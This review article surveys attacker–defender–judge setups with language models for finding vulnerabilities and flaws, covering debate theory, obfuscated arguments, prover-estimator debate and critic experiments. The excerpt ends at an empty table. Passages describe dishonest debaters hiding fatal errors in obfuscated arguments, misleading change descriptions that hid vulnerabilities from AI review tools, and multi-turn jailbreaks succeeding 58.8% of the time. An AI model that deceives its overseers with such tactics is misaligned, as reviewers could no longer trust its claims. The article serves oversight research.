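# Finding flaws with language models in attacker, defender and judge roles

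## What the attacker, the defender and the judge do

Companies and researchers use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to check work as well as produce it. The work may be a program, an exam answer, or another chatbot's reply to a dangerous request. The simplest method is a lone judge, a single model that reads the item once and gives a verdict, but it often misses flaws. Researchers have therefore tried dividing the job among an attacker that looks for flaws, a defender that responds to the attacker's claims, and a judge that decides between them. Each role may have its own model, or one model may play several roles under different instructions. A model with such a role is usually called an agent. The set-up resembles a trial, and in AI safety it goes back to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues for debates between AI systems.

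The names of the roles vary from paper to paper. The attacker is also called the critic, prosecutor, auditor or red team. The defender is also called the code author or blue team, and the judge is sometimes called a review board.

### A missing bounds check

C programs copy data in memory without checking sizes unless the programmer writes a check. Without that check, a copy can run past the end of its allotted space, which may crash the program or expose private data.

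The function `cdf_read_short_sector` in `file`, a utility that identifies file types, makes a copy of this kind. NVD's *CVE-2014-0207*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists a flaw in the function that let a crafted document stop the program. Alonso (2014), in *CVE-2014-0207 file*, reported the flaw to Red Hat as an insufficient boundary check.

In *MAVUL*, Li, Joshi and colleagues (2025) gave a function of the same name to their system for finding vulnerabilities. An "analyst" agent read the code, looked up the function that calls it, and judged it not vulnerable because the code "includes boundary checks before performing memory operations". The code does check the starting position of the copy against the size of the source table, but it doesn't check how many bytes the copy will read from there.

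A second agent, the "architect", then challenged the verdict. It objected that the function relies on an `assert`, a statement that halts the program when a condition fails but that developers can switch off in released versions, and that nothing checks whether the destination has room for the incoming bytes. The analyst re-examined the code and changed its verdict to buffer overflow. The architect agreed, and the exchange ended in its second round.

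MAVUL did catch a missed flaw here, but the example is slightly messy. MAVUL has no defender, so no agent argued the other side. The agent that finally marked the answer correct had been given the true answer, which works for scoring an experiment but is impossible when nobody yet knows whether the code is sound. Neither agent spotted the hole in the position check, so although the verdict was right, the reasons for it only partly matched the official description.

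For a complete trial, Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Trial Begin*, offer a better example. Their system, VulTrial, examined a function from TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-37687 Detail*, the function fails to check for negative positions in a list, so an intruder who supplies a doctored model can read arbitrary data from memory. VulTrial's four agents handled it as follows:

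- The security researcher, who attacks, reported two flaws: the out-of-bounds read, and a supposed mishandling of data types.
- The code author, who defends, conceded the out-of-bounds read and proposed a fix. It rejected the complaint about data types, because the code already deals safely with unsupported types.
- A moderator summarised both positions without taking a side.
- The review board, which judges, ruled the out-of-bounds read valid, of high severity and in need of an immediate fix. It called the other complaint partially valid and recommended monitoring.

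One valid, severe flaw was enough for VulTrial to class the function as vulnerable. Widyasari and colleagues do not report whether a lone judge would have called this function safe, so the example shows how the procedure works but not whether it outperforms one.

### Where a lone judge goes wrong

A judge model can score one item at a time, pick the better of two, or work through a checklist (Yu's 2025 review, *When AIs Judge AIs*). On open-ended chat answers, strong judges track average human preferences well, with reported correlations often between 0.8 and 0.9. Spotting a flaw in an answer that looks correct is harder. Judges in *Beyond Consensus* (2025) recognised over 96% of valid outputs but under 25% of invalid ones. MAVUL's analyst made a similar mistake when it assumed that a check it saw was sufficient.

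Lone judges also tend to accept the framing that the author or the questioner supplies. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 435 flawed C and C++ functions and 435 sound counterparts, changing only the sentences around the code. The models caught about 20 percentage points more of the flawed functions when asked to find violations of secure coding guidelines than when asked to verify that the code followed them.

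The five open-source models also caught more flaws, by about 18 points, when the prompt attributed the code to a newly hired junior developer than when it named a principal security engineer formerly of Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero. For most of them, the gap came mainly from missing more flaws under the senior engineer's name, since the junior's name barely changed their results from a neutral prompt. GPT 5.2 leaned the other way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed little overall change because its flipped verdicts on individual functions nearly cancelled out, with 12 in one direction and 15 in the other.

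These commercial models now have successors. The evidence on the effect of deliberately misleading text is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from production review tools by repeatedly refining the description attached to a code change. It also cites a test by Thornton in which adversarial comments had no significant effect on frontier models, though the test used only 100 samples.

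A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models 29 comparisons, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on that comparison. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so verdicts should be more stable in ordinary use.

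Larger judges also have this problem. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. Verdicts that flip are also less accurate. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of stable pairs but on only 47% to 51% of pairs that flipped, which is close to chance.

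Adding advocates does not by itself fix this, because one of them still has to go first. It also creates a risk that the judge sides with the better advocate instead of the better case. Suttle and Lillis (2026) study that risk in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* by having model advocates of varying skill argue split appeal-court decisions before a model judge. They argue that a good judge has to be open to persuasion without letting the advocates' skill decide the outcome.

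### Three designs

The roles fit together in three main ways: argument over a fixed item, live attack, and refutation.

In an argument over a fixed item, an attacker and a defender argue before a judge about a program or answer that does not change. VulTrial and CourtEval both work this way. In CourtEval, one of the systems in Yu's review, a grader scores a text, a critic attacks the score, a defender replies and the grader revises the score. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the format to chatbot replies, with a critic and a defender arguing over whether a reply is harmful.

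*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a variant in which the critic may agree with the answer if it finds nothing wrong. The paper compares this variant with consultancy, where the judge hears only the side that defends the answer.

This design is mainly meant to reduce missed flaws, since the attacker gives the judge a specific place to look. The defender makes the judge less likely to flag sound code. VulTrial's test set pairs each flawed function with a nearly identical sound one. When Widyasari and colleagues removed the code author, who acts as the defender, the share of pairs in which the system flagged both functions rose from 35% to 64%.

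In a live attack, the attacker sends inputs to a working system, rather than inspecting a finished item, and uses the responses to try again. The defender is the system, with any safeguards it has. A human or model judge then labels each attempt. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that made the system misbehave.

Lin and colleagues built a benchmark that covers 12 ways of making harmful requests to 11 target models, with human labels on the replies. Plain requests succeeded 4.9% of the time, while Actor, a method that spreads the request over several turns of conversation, succeeded 58.8% of the time. Someone who read only the replies to the plain requests would have thought these models far safer than they were. Live attack therefore also targets missed flaws, especially those that appear only under pressure.

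After a search ends, refuters receive the list of reported flaws and try to disprove each one, in order to catch false alarms. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) gives these agents a "kill mandate", which means they try to disprove the claim and have no duty to be balanced.

*VulAgent* (2025) describes a typical example of catching a false alarm. VulTrial had reported five vulnerabilities in `search_make_new`, a function in the software library libevent, although the benchmark labels the function as not vulnerable. VulAgent's agents flagged similar possible flaws, and a validator then checked each one against the code. One was a crash on a missing value, which an explicit test in the function prevents.

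Refutation cannot recover a flaw that nobody reported. *Code-Augur* (2026) points out that when a bug-hunting agent judges a piece of code secure, it never flags that code, so the later testing stage never examines it. If MAVUL's analyst had sent its first verdict straight to a team of refuters, they would have had no reported flaw to refute.

Real systems mix the designs. For example, Agarwal's system has some agents argue for each reported flaw and others argue against it, to avoid throwing out good reports.

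### Choices that change the outcome

Two systems with the same roles can behave quite differently, and four choices account for much of this.

More rounds of argument do not reliably improve results. VulTrial got both functions of a pair right 22% of the time after one round and 19% after three. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and measured no change. But MAVUL improved with more rounds. Its analyst can look up more code between rounds, so a new round may add facts, whereas VulTrial's agents have only the function and each other's arguments. The judge's strength seems to matter too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra rebuttal helped a weakened judge but not a standard one. Lin and colleagues let the argument stop early, once the critic and defender agree on the level of risk or start repeating themselves.

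**Who sees what.** An agent that reads another agent's reasoning may adopt it. Agarwal therefore shows some reviewers only the claim, without the argument for it, and gives more weight to an independent disagreement from one of them than to consensus among agents that have read everything. Elasky and colleagues have both sides write each speech at the same time, so neither can tailor its speech to the other's. In VulTrial, by contrast, after the security researcher first examines the code, each agent sees what the earlier ones wrote.

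**Same or different model families.** Copies of one model may all miss the same flaw for the same reason, such as similar training data, so Agarwal adds a critic from another developer's model family. This may add little independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. Agarwal requires an execution test before reporting a security flaw to a project's maintainers. The test runs the code or the exploit, so it does not depend on any model's opinion.

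In CourtEval, the agent that gave the original score also makes the final decision, while VulTrial leaves it to a board that took no part in the argument. When Widyasari and colleagues removed both the moderator and the board from VulTrial, and counted a function as vulnerable whenever the code author conceded anything, the system flagged both functions in 94% of pairs. The threshold for flagging a function matters as much as who decides. VulTrial's board can call a flaw valid and still leave the function unflagged if it rates the severity below high. Lowering that threshold will catch more real flaws but also produce more false alarms.

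### Measuring what a reviewer catches

That last trade-off makes it easy to mistake a reviewer that flags too many items for a good one. Suppose four reviewers each check the same 100 items, 20 flawed and 80 sound.

| Reviewer | Flawed items flagged (of 20) | Sound items flagged (of 80) | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision | Recall minus false alarm rate | Cohen's kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
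| Lone judge | 10 | 8 | 50% | 10% | 56% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Eager judge | 16 | 32 | 80% | 40% | 33% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Discerning judge | 16 | 8 | 80% | 10% | 67% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Lone judge plus perfect refuter | 10 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Recall is the share of real flaws that the reviewer flags, which is 10 of 20 for the lone judge. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags, 8 of 80. Precision is the share of flagged items that really have a flaw, 10 of 18. Papers differ on what counts as a "positive". Elasky and colleagues call it a "false positive" when a judge endorses a wrong answer, which is a missed flaw in the terms used here.

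The eager judge has a recall of 80%, compared with 50% for the lone judge, but its false alarm rate is also 30 points higher. The difference between recall and the false alarm rate, which statisticians call Youden's J, is therefore 0.40 for both. J is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect reviewer. Someone who flags all 100 items also scores 0, despite a recall of 100%. The eager judge flags more items than the lone judge but is no better at telling flawed items from sound ones. The discerning judge has the same recall as the eager judge without the extra false alarms, so its J is higher.

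Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond chance. Here it compares the reviewer's verdicts with the correct answers. The lone judge is right on 82% of items. It flags 18% of items and 20% have a flaw, so we would expect agreement by chance on 0.18 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.80 = 69.2% of them. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain: (0.82 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or 0.42.

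Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "flawed" and "sound". F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. The lone judge's F1 is 0.53 for "flawed" and 0.89 for "sound", so its macro-F1 is 0.71. Because both verdicts count equally, a judge can't score well by always giving the more common one.

In the bottom row of the table, a perfect refuter removes every false alarm and raises kappa from 0.42 to 0.62, close to the discerning judge's 0.65, but this reviewer still misses half the flaws. Recall and the false alarm rate are therefore needed separately, because a summary number like kappa can't show whether a system finds more flaws or only discards more false alarms.

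Precision also depends on the share of items that have flaws. If only 20 items in 1,000 had a flaw, the same lone judge would catch 10 and raise 98 false alarms, and its precision would fall from 56% to 9% although its behaviour had not changed. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer Youden's J partly because it does not depend on this share. In their example, where 8.3% of items have violations, selecting by macro-F1 gives a judge with 57% recall, while selecting by J gives one with 76%. However, J gives equal weight to the rates of missed flaws and false alarms, which may not suit a hospital or a bank.

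The eager judge is a hypothetical example, but Shahriar and colleagues found models that behave this way. LLaMA 3.3 flagged 41 percentage points more of the flawed functions and 45 points more of the sound ones when told that an earlier automated analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE" than when told it had marked the code "SAFE". Across the models and prompts, recall and false alarms rose and fell almost together, and models often switched to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw. An attacker told to find something wrong also has a prompt that encourages it to report flaws. If an experiment reports only that its attacker caught more flaws, the attacker may have been better at recognizing them or just more likely to flag any code.

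## Why opposed roles might find more: the theory

Anyone arguing for opposed roles has to explain how dividing the work could make the same models better at telling flawed items from sound ones, rather than just making them flag more of both. There are three explanations, one from complexity theory, one from economics and one from basic probability. All three rest on assumptions that prompted language models only partly meet.

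### Checking one named flaw

A reviewer has to look at all of a program to call it sound, but one bad line is enough to call it flawed, and if somebody else points out that line, the reviewer only has to look there. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game based on this asymmetry. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but neither agent has to lie, and both may defend the same answer. This makes it looser than most attacker-defender systems, where the designer assigns the sides in advance.

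Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. A complete comparison would also cover beaches, weather and prices, but the debate stays short because it follows only the line of argument on which the two sides still disagree. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and the claim could be false in any given setting.

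Their example of counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save the judge. Alice states how many primes are below a billion and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks a half with a wrong count, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and check whether that number is prime.

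The general result uses an idealised judge, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone on a question q, H can settle problems in the class P. If one adviser may give it a piece of evidence x, it can settle problems in the class NP, which have the form "is there an x that makes H(q, x) say yes?" This is roughly the position of a judge in consultancy. An opponent's reply y adds a second quantifier, so the question becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or "is there an x for which H says yes whatever the reply y?" Each further turn adds another quantifier. Irving and colleagues prove that, when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve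 with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same narrowing might work in code review. One model submits a large change to a program, and a second claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step. The second picks out one step, a call to an outside library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system runs a different version. A human can check the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

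*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little the judge has to read. It represents a calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates with two inputs each. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob named, which takes log₂(s) bits for a circuit of s gates, and then reads that gate's output and two inputs, one bit each. For a circuit of about a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

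Bob, however, has to find the bad gate among a million, and the proof gives him unlimited computing power to do it. The attacker now does the searching instead of the judge, and the theorem doesn't account for the computation this takes. If the attacker can't find the missing bounds check either, the judge is no better off than before. The argument therefore supports the claim that a much weaker judge can confirm a flaw if the attacker can find it, but not the broader claim that debate finds more flaws.

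### Why pay two partisans?

The economists' argument is about whether investigators make the effort to look for evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) proposed a reason why courts and governments rely on people who each argue for one side, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model compactly. A decision-maker can adopt project A, adopt project B or keep the status quo. Evidence may exist for A, for B, for both or for neither, and if both kinds turn up, they cancel out and the status quo is best. Looking into one project takes an investigator effort K and turns up evidence with probability x. The decision-maker can't verify effort or write a contract that depends on the evidence, so pay can depend only on the final decision.

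Now suppose a single neutral investigator gets the same pay whether A or B wins. If she has already found evidence for A, looking into B costs her K and can only cancel her first finding and restore the status quo. She will carry on only if she earns at least K/x more from the status quo than from A. If she had found nothing on A, she would look into B only if she earned at least K/x more from B than from the status quo. No contract satisfies both conditions, so a single investigator will not reliably search both sides.

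Using two partisans solves the problem. Each earns a wage only if her own project wins, which happens when she finds evidence and her rival doesn't. The probability of this is x(1 − x), so a wage of K/(x(1 − x)) is just enough to make her search. If x is one half, the wage is 4K and she collects it one time in four. On average, the decision-maker therefore pays each partisan K, which exactly covers her effort, and gets both sides investigated. Similarly, in bug-hunting, a reviewer who has found a suspicious line has little reason to look for a check elsewhere in the code that makes it harmless, but a defender does.

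The parallel is loose, though, because agents in this model cannot forge or hide evidence, while language models readily report flaws that aren't there. A prompted language model also doesn't earn a wage. The closest equivalent is training that rewards each model when the judge sides with it, which Irving and colleagues propose.

Economists have also found cases where opposition weakens the search. Beniers and colleagues model an investigation with two periods. If one partisan finds evidence in the first, the other can no longer win outright and stops searching, unless the decision-maker also pays partisans when the status quo is kept. Having the partisans search one after the other is cheaper, but it takes longer or covers less.

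In *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, Lefebvre and Martimort (2026) let interest groups hide what they find, which changes their incentive to search. Suppose a yes-or-no question has even odds, and a group that wants "yes" learns the answer 60% of the time. If it stays silent, the decision-maker suspects it of hiding a "no", and the probability of "yes" drops from 50% to 29%. If a second group wants "no" and learns the answer equally often, silence from both leaves the probability at 50%. Silence then hurts each group's case less, so each searches less. In their model, groups search hardest when each has its own topic. For a team of attackers, that would mean giving each one its own kind of flaw or part of the program, instead of assigning a rival to the same one.

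### Several searchers and a filter

Several reviewers may find more flaws than one reviewer would, even without better incentives. Suppose a lone reviewer misses 40% of flaws and raises false alarms on 10% of sound items. Now suppose three such reviewers search separately, and an item is flagged if any of them reports it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.4³, or 6.4%. But the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, because each sound item has three chances to be flagged wrongly.

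The next stage is a filter, which could be a defender and judge or a team of refuters. If it keeps 90% of the true reports and 30% of the false ones, recall falls from 94% to 84% and the false alarm rate falls from 27% to 8%. The full system then does better than the lone reviewer on both measures.

| Arrangement | Recall | False alarm rate | Recall minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone reviewer | 60% | 10% | 0.50 |
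| Lone reviewer plus filter | 54% | 3% | 0.51 |
| Three searchers, majority vote | 65% | 3% | 0.62 |
| Three searchers, any report counts | 94% | 27% | 0.67 |
| Three searchers plus filter | 84% | 8% | 0.76 |
| Three searchers plus filter, 30% shared blind spot | 63% | 8% | 0.55 |

The extra searchers supply all of the gain in recall, and the filter keeps their false alarms tolerable. But the filter must remove a larger share of false reports than of true ones. A filter that kept 60% of both would leave recall at 56% and false alarms at 16%, which is worse than the lone reviewer on both measures. The filter can discriminate better than the searchers only if checking a named flaw is easier than finding one, so the calculation depends on the complexity theorists' point.

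Independence is the weaker assumption. Suppose all reviewers share a blind spot that hides 30 of every 100 flaws. The lone reviewer still misses 40, so it misses 10 of the other 70. Three searchers find nearly all of those 70 and the filter keeps nine in ten, so recall is about 63%, barely above the lone reviewer's 60%. More searchers can't raise recall above 63%, because they can find at most 70% of flaws before the filter removes a tenth of them. Adding searchers also increases false alarms, and ten would raise at least one on 65% of sound items before filtering and 20% after.

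False alarms can also overlap. If all three searchers flag the same harmless oddities, the false alarm rate stays closer to 10% than 27%. Correlated mistakes therefore reduce both the extra flaws that additional searchers find and the extra false alarms they raise. Kim and colleagues found highly correlated errors across model families, so both effects are probably much smaller in real teams than they would be if searchers erred independently.

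### Flaws that neither side can find

The original debate theorem assumes that both players have unlimited computation. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a problem they found with limited players in 2020, when they tried the game with human debaters and judges on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for anyone to locate. They call these obfuscated arguments.

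Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater can show with a quick test that the number has factors, without finding them. The dishonest debater claims it has none, and splits the claim in two by saying that no prime factor lies below some number X and none lies above it. Both debaters know that at least one half is false. But the honest one can't say which without learning something about where the factors lie, and if it could do that reliably at every split, it could factor the number. Almost any step the judge inspects will look fine.

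Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might learn to distrust this trick. The physics arguments were harder to spot, and they are easy to make. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if its answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, then repeats the process. After enough rounds, it has several false claims to build on, even if it doesn't know which ones are false.

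Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. In two honest examples from Barnes and Christiano, less than half of the argument took around 30 steps, and the widest disagreement over any final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. If 30 independent steps each had a 96% chance of being right, the whole argument would have only a 29% chance of being right. A judge who trusts long arguments unless someone can name the error will miss obfuscated flaws, but one who distrusts them whenever an opponent says there must be a mistake somewhere will reject some sound arguments. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate between limited players can verify only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. Five years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still listed the problem as a subject of active research.

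### Writing out every step

One way to stop a defender from hiding an error is to make it write out its whole calculation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one side does this and the other names a single wrong step. Either side may also question a fresh copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent. For a calculation of T steps, the honest side's work grows only slightly faster than T, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge must ask human raters doesn't depend on T.

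Human raters disagree with each other, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to noisy judgements. Their example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The first model excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of raters would see a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the second model objects, raters look at only that study, and the first model wins if the raters' verdicts are close enough to its prediction.

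This version requires that the final conclusion change little when raters' probabilities shift slightly. The number of ratings it needs can also be very large, even though it is constant. With the constants in the published protocol, and a conclusion that shifts no more than those probabilities do, settling one objection takes about 20 million ratings. Proofs of this kind are seldom optimized for tight constants, and a working system would presumably use far fewer ratings, but the theorem doesn't establish how few would be enough.

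The larger burden falls on the defender. For the code change described earlier, it would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail that a patient human could check it. An expert's hunch that a design is unsafe may be impossible to write out in this way. The models must also predict human judgements accurately, and the proof does not protect against consistent errors by the raters.

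### Putting odds on each claim

Prover-estimator debate is designed to avoid both the full write-up and the obfuscation. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator only gives a probability for each one and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim until a human can judge what is left. Along the way, the prover earns rewards for exposing errors or inconsistencies in the estimates, but only if it gets the direction right.

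Suppose the prover has split a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part the prover picks will most likely be true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again in the same way, the next error is about 0.01. The prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, because it has to point to a mistake in the estimator's probabilities and can't find one.

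Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover in this game, some estimator with moderately more computing power limits the prover's average reward to a level set by how often the prover answers correctly. They also prove that an honest prover wins a positive reward against any estimator if the prover's argument is stable and it can answer all its own smaller claims.

A conclusion is stable if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

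Security claims fit this condition badly. "The program is safe" usually means that every part of it is safe, and for a claim with q parts that must all hold, the definition gives ρ = q. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Over three rounds, that is on the order of 64 debates for the drug example and 1,000 for a program split into ten parts each time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a coding model could supply overlapping tests, so that the claim doesn't depend on any single test. If an honest prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even if the claim is true. This leads to more false alarms on sound programs but fewer missed flaws.

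Two further gaps separate this theorem from a usable system. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still get a particular program wrong. The proof also shows that a good estimator exists without giving a way to build one, since each step of the construction needs the true answers. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an open question.

### Is an opponent necessary?

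In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that nobody can count on having such a pair. They propose instead using a single untrusted model that proves its answer to the judge.

Theorists have long known that one prover can be enough for problems with an exact mathematical definition. Those results don't hold when the calculation depends on a black box such as human judgement, which is the main theoretical reason for adding an opponent. Chen and colleagues show that single-prover proofs still work in some of these cases. One is a calculation whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. The judge can then rely on spot checks. If at least 5% of the answers would have to be wrong to change the result, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer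 when the result is wrong.

A missing bounds check is the opposite case. If one function in 10,000 has the flaw, 60 random checks find it 0.6% of the time. An opponent that knows where to look helps most when a single error spoils the whole, but prover-estimator debate is least efficient in those cases. Doubly-efficient debate can handle them if someone writes out the full argument and raters agree on each step.

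### Players who are not optimal

All these results concern players that choose the best available strategy, or at least respond to rewards. Irving and colleagues say that no practical system will reach optimal play, and they only hope that near-optimal players will behave well. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Two debaters might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and one of them could then start winning by lying again.

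Most systems in use skip this training and tell an existing model that it is a security auditor or a defence lawyer. That instruction changes what the model writes and perhaps where it looks for flaws, but it doesn't reward the model for winning or enable it to detect flaws it couldn't detect before.

The theories also conflict on which models to use. Irving and colleagues want opponents of equal strength, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its rival can't refute, and they suggest using the same model on both sides. But identical copies are the most likely to miss the same flaws. A different model may see other flaws, but it may also be too weak to argue for them. For prompted models, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising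 them.

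## Experiments with known answers: what adding a critic does

To find out whether a critic makes a judge more discerning, researchers need items whose flaws they already know. They can plant the flaws themselves or choose tasks where a program can check every answer, then count exactly what a reviewer missed and what it wrongly flagged. But these items tend to be short and self-contained, so a good result on them may not carry over to a large codebase or a vague question.

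### Earlier experiments, 2022 to 2024

In the early experiments, the critic assisted people. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries of stories and articles, then asked paid labellers to find as many faults in the summaries as they could. Some summaries had a flaw that their writer had planted and tried to hide. Labellers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, while those also shown up to eight of the model's critiques found it 45% of the time.

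The assisted labellers were selective about which complaints they accepted. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of their critiques valid, against 73% for unassisted labellers. Because the assisted labellers wrote more critiques, they also wrote more invalid ones. The models also seemed to detect some poor summaries without being able to state the fault, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models.

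In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested critics on code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and trained a model, CriticGPT, to write reviews that contractors rated highly. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors typically spent about fifty minutes on each program. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

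CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. In general, models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones, the same trade-off as with the eager judge. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews achieved the best compromise, writing more complete reviews than contractors alone and reporting fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone.

OpenAI also had ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on many of these and sent the ones it objected to back to contractors, along with the objection. In 24% of cases, the contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell substantially in 6% of cases. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because it had selected which answers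 went back with critiques. In about three quarters of the cases it selected, the contractor rejected the objection or considered it minor.

Neither experiment had a defender. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested a full debate on reading-comprehension questions, with two models arguing for opposing answers before a judge who could not see the text. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. With stronger judges, accuracy in debate reached 75.6%, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judge's accuracy, while making the consultant more persuasive lowered it.

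One reason to doubt that this result applies to finding flaws is that the debaters had a text the judge could not see. They may have helped by passing on evidence from it, whereas a code reviewer already has the code. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks without a hidden text, including mathematics, coding and logic. On these, debate had little or no advantage over a judge that answered the question itself.

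The other reason is that the baseline was weak. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), debate's advantage in these experiments appeared when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge that can't check anything and tends to believe what it is told will then be right about half the time, and adding almost any second speaker will improve on that.

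### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues designed their experiment around both problems. The judge sees the whole task and the whole answer. Nobody has to argue for an answer they were handed: a "proposer" writes its own solution and defends it, and the critic, which is the same model as the proposer, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A smaller or older model then judges whether the solution is right. They compared four formats:

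- Lone judge, which they call opening-only consultancy: the judge sees the problem and the proposer's solution.
- Consultancy: the proposer also makes two speeches defending its solution.
- Opening-only debate: the judge sees the problem, the solution and the critic's initial review, but no speeches.
- Full debate: the proposer and critic also make two speeches each.

For tasks, Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

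Working alone, the proposers solved 60% to 74% of their tasks. The judges solved 52% to 65% of the programming problems, but only 13% and 29% of the puzzles.

### What the critic changed

The table below gives the results for all five pairs of models, in percentage points. The first column of results compares full debate with consultancy. The other three compare the judge working alone with the same judge after it reads the critic's review.

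| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Macro-F1, debate vs consultancy | Macro-F1, review vs lone judge | Recall, review vs lone judge | False alarm rate, review vs lone judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
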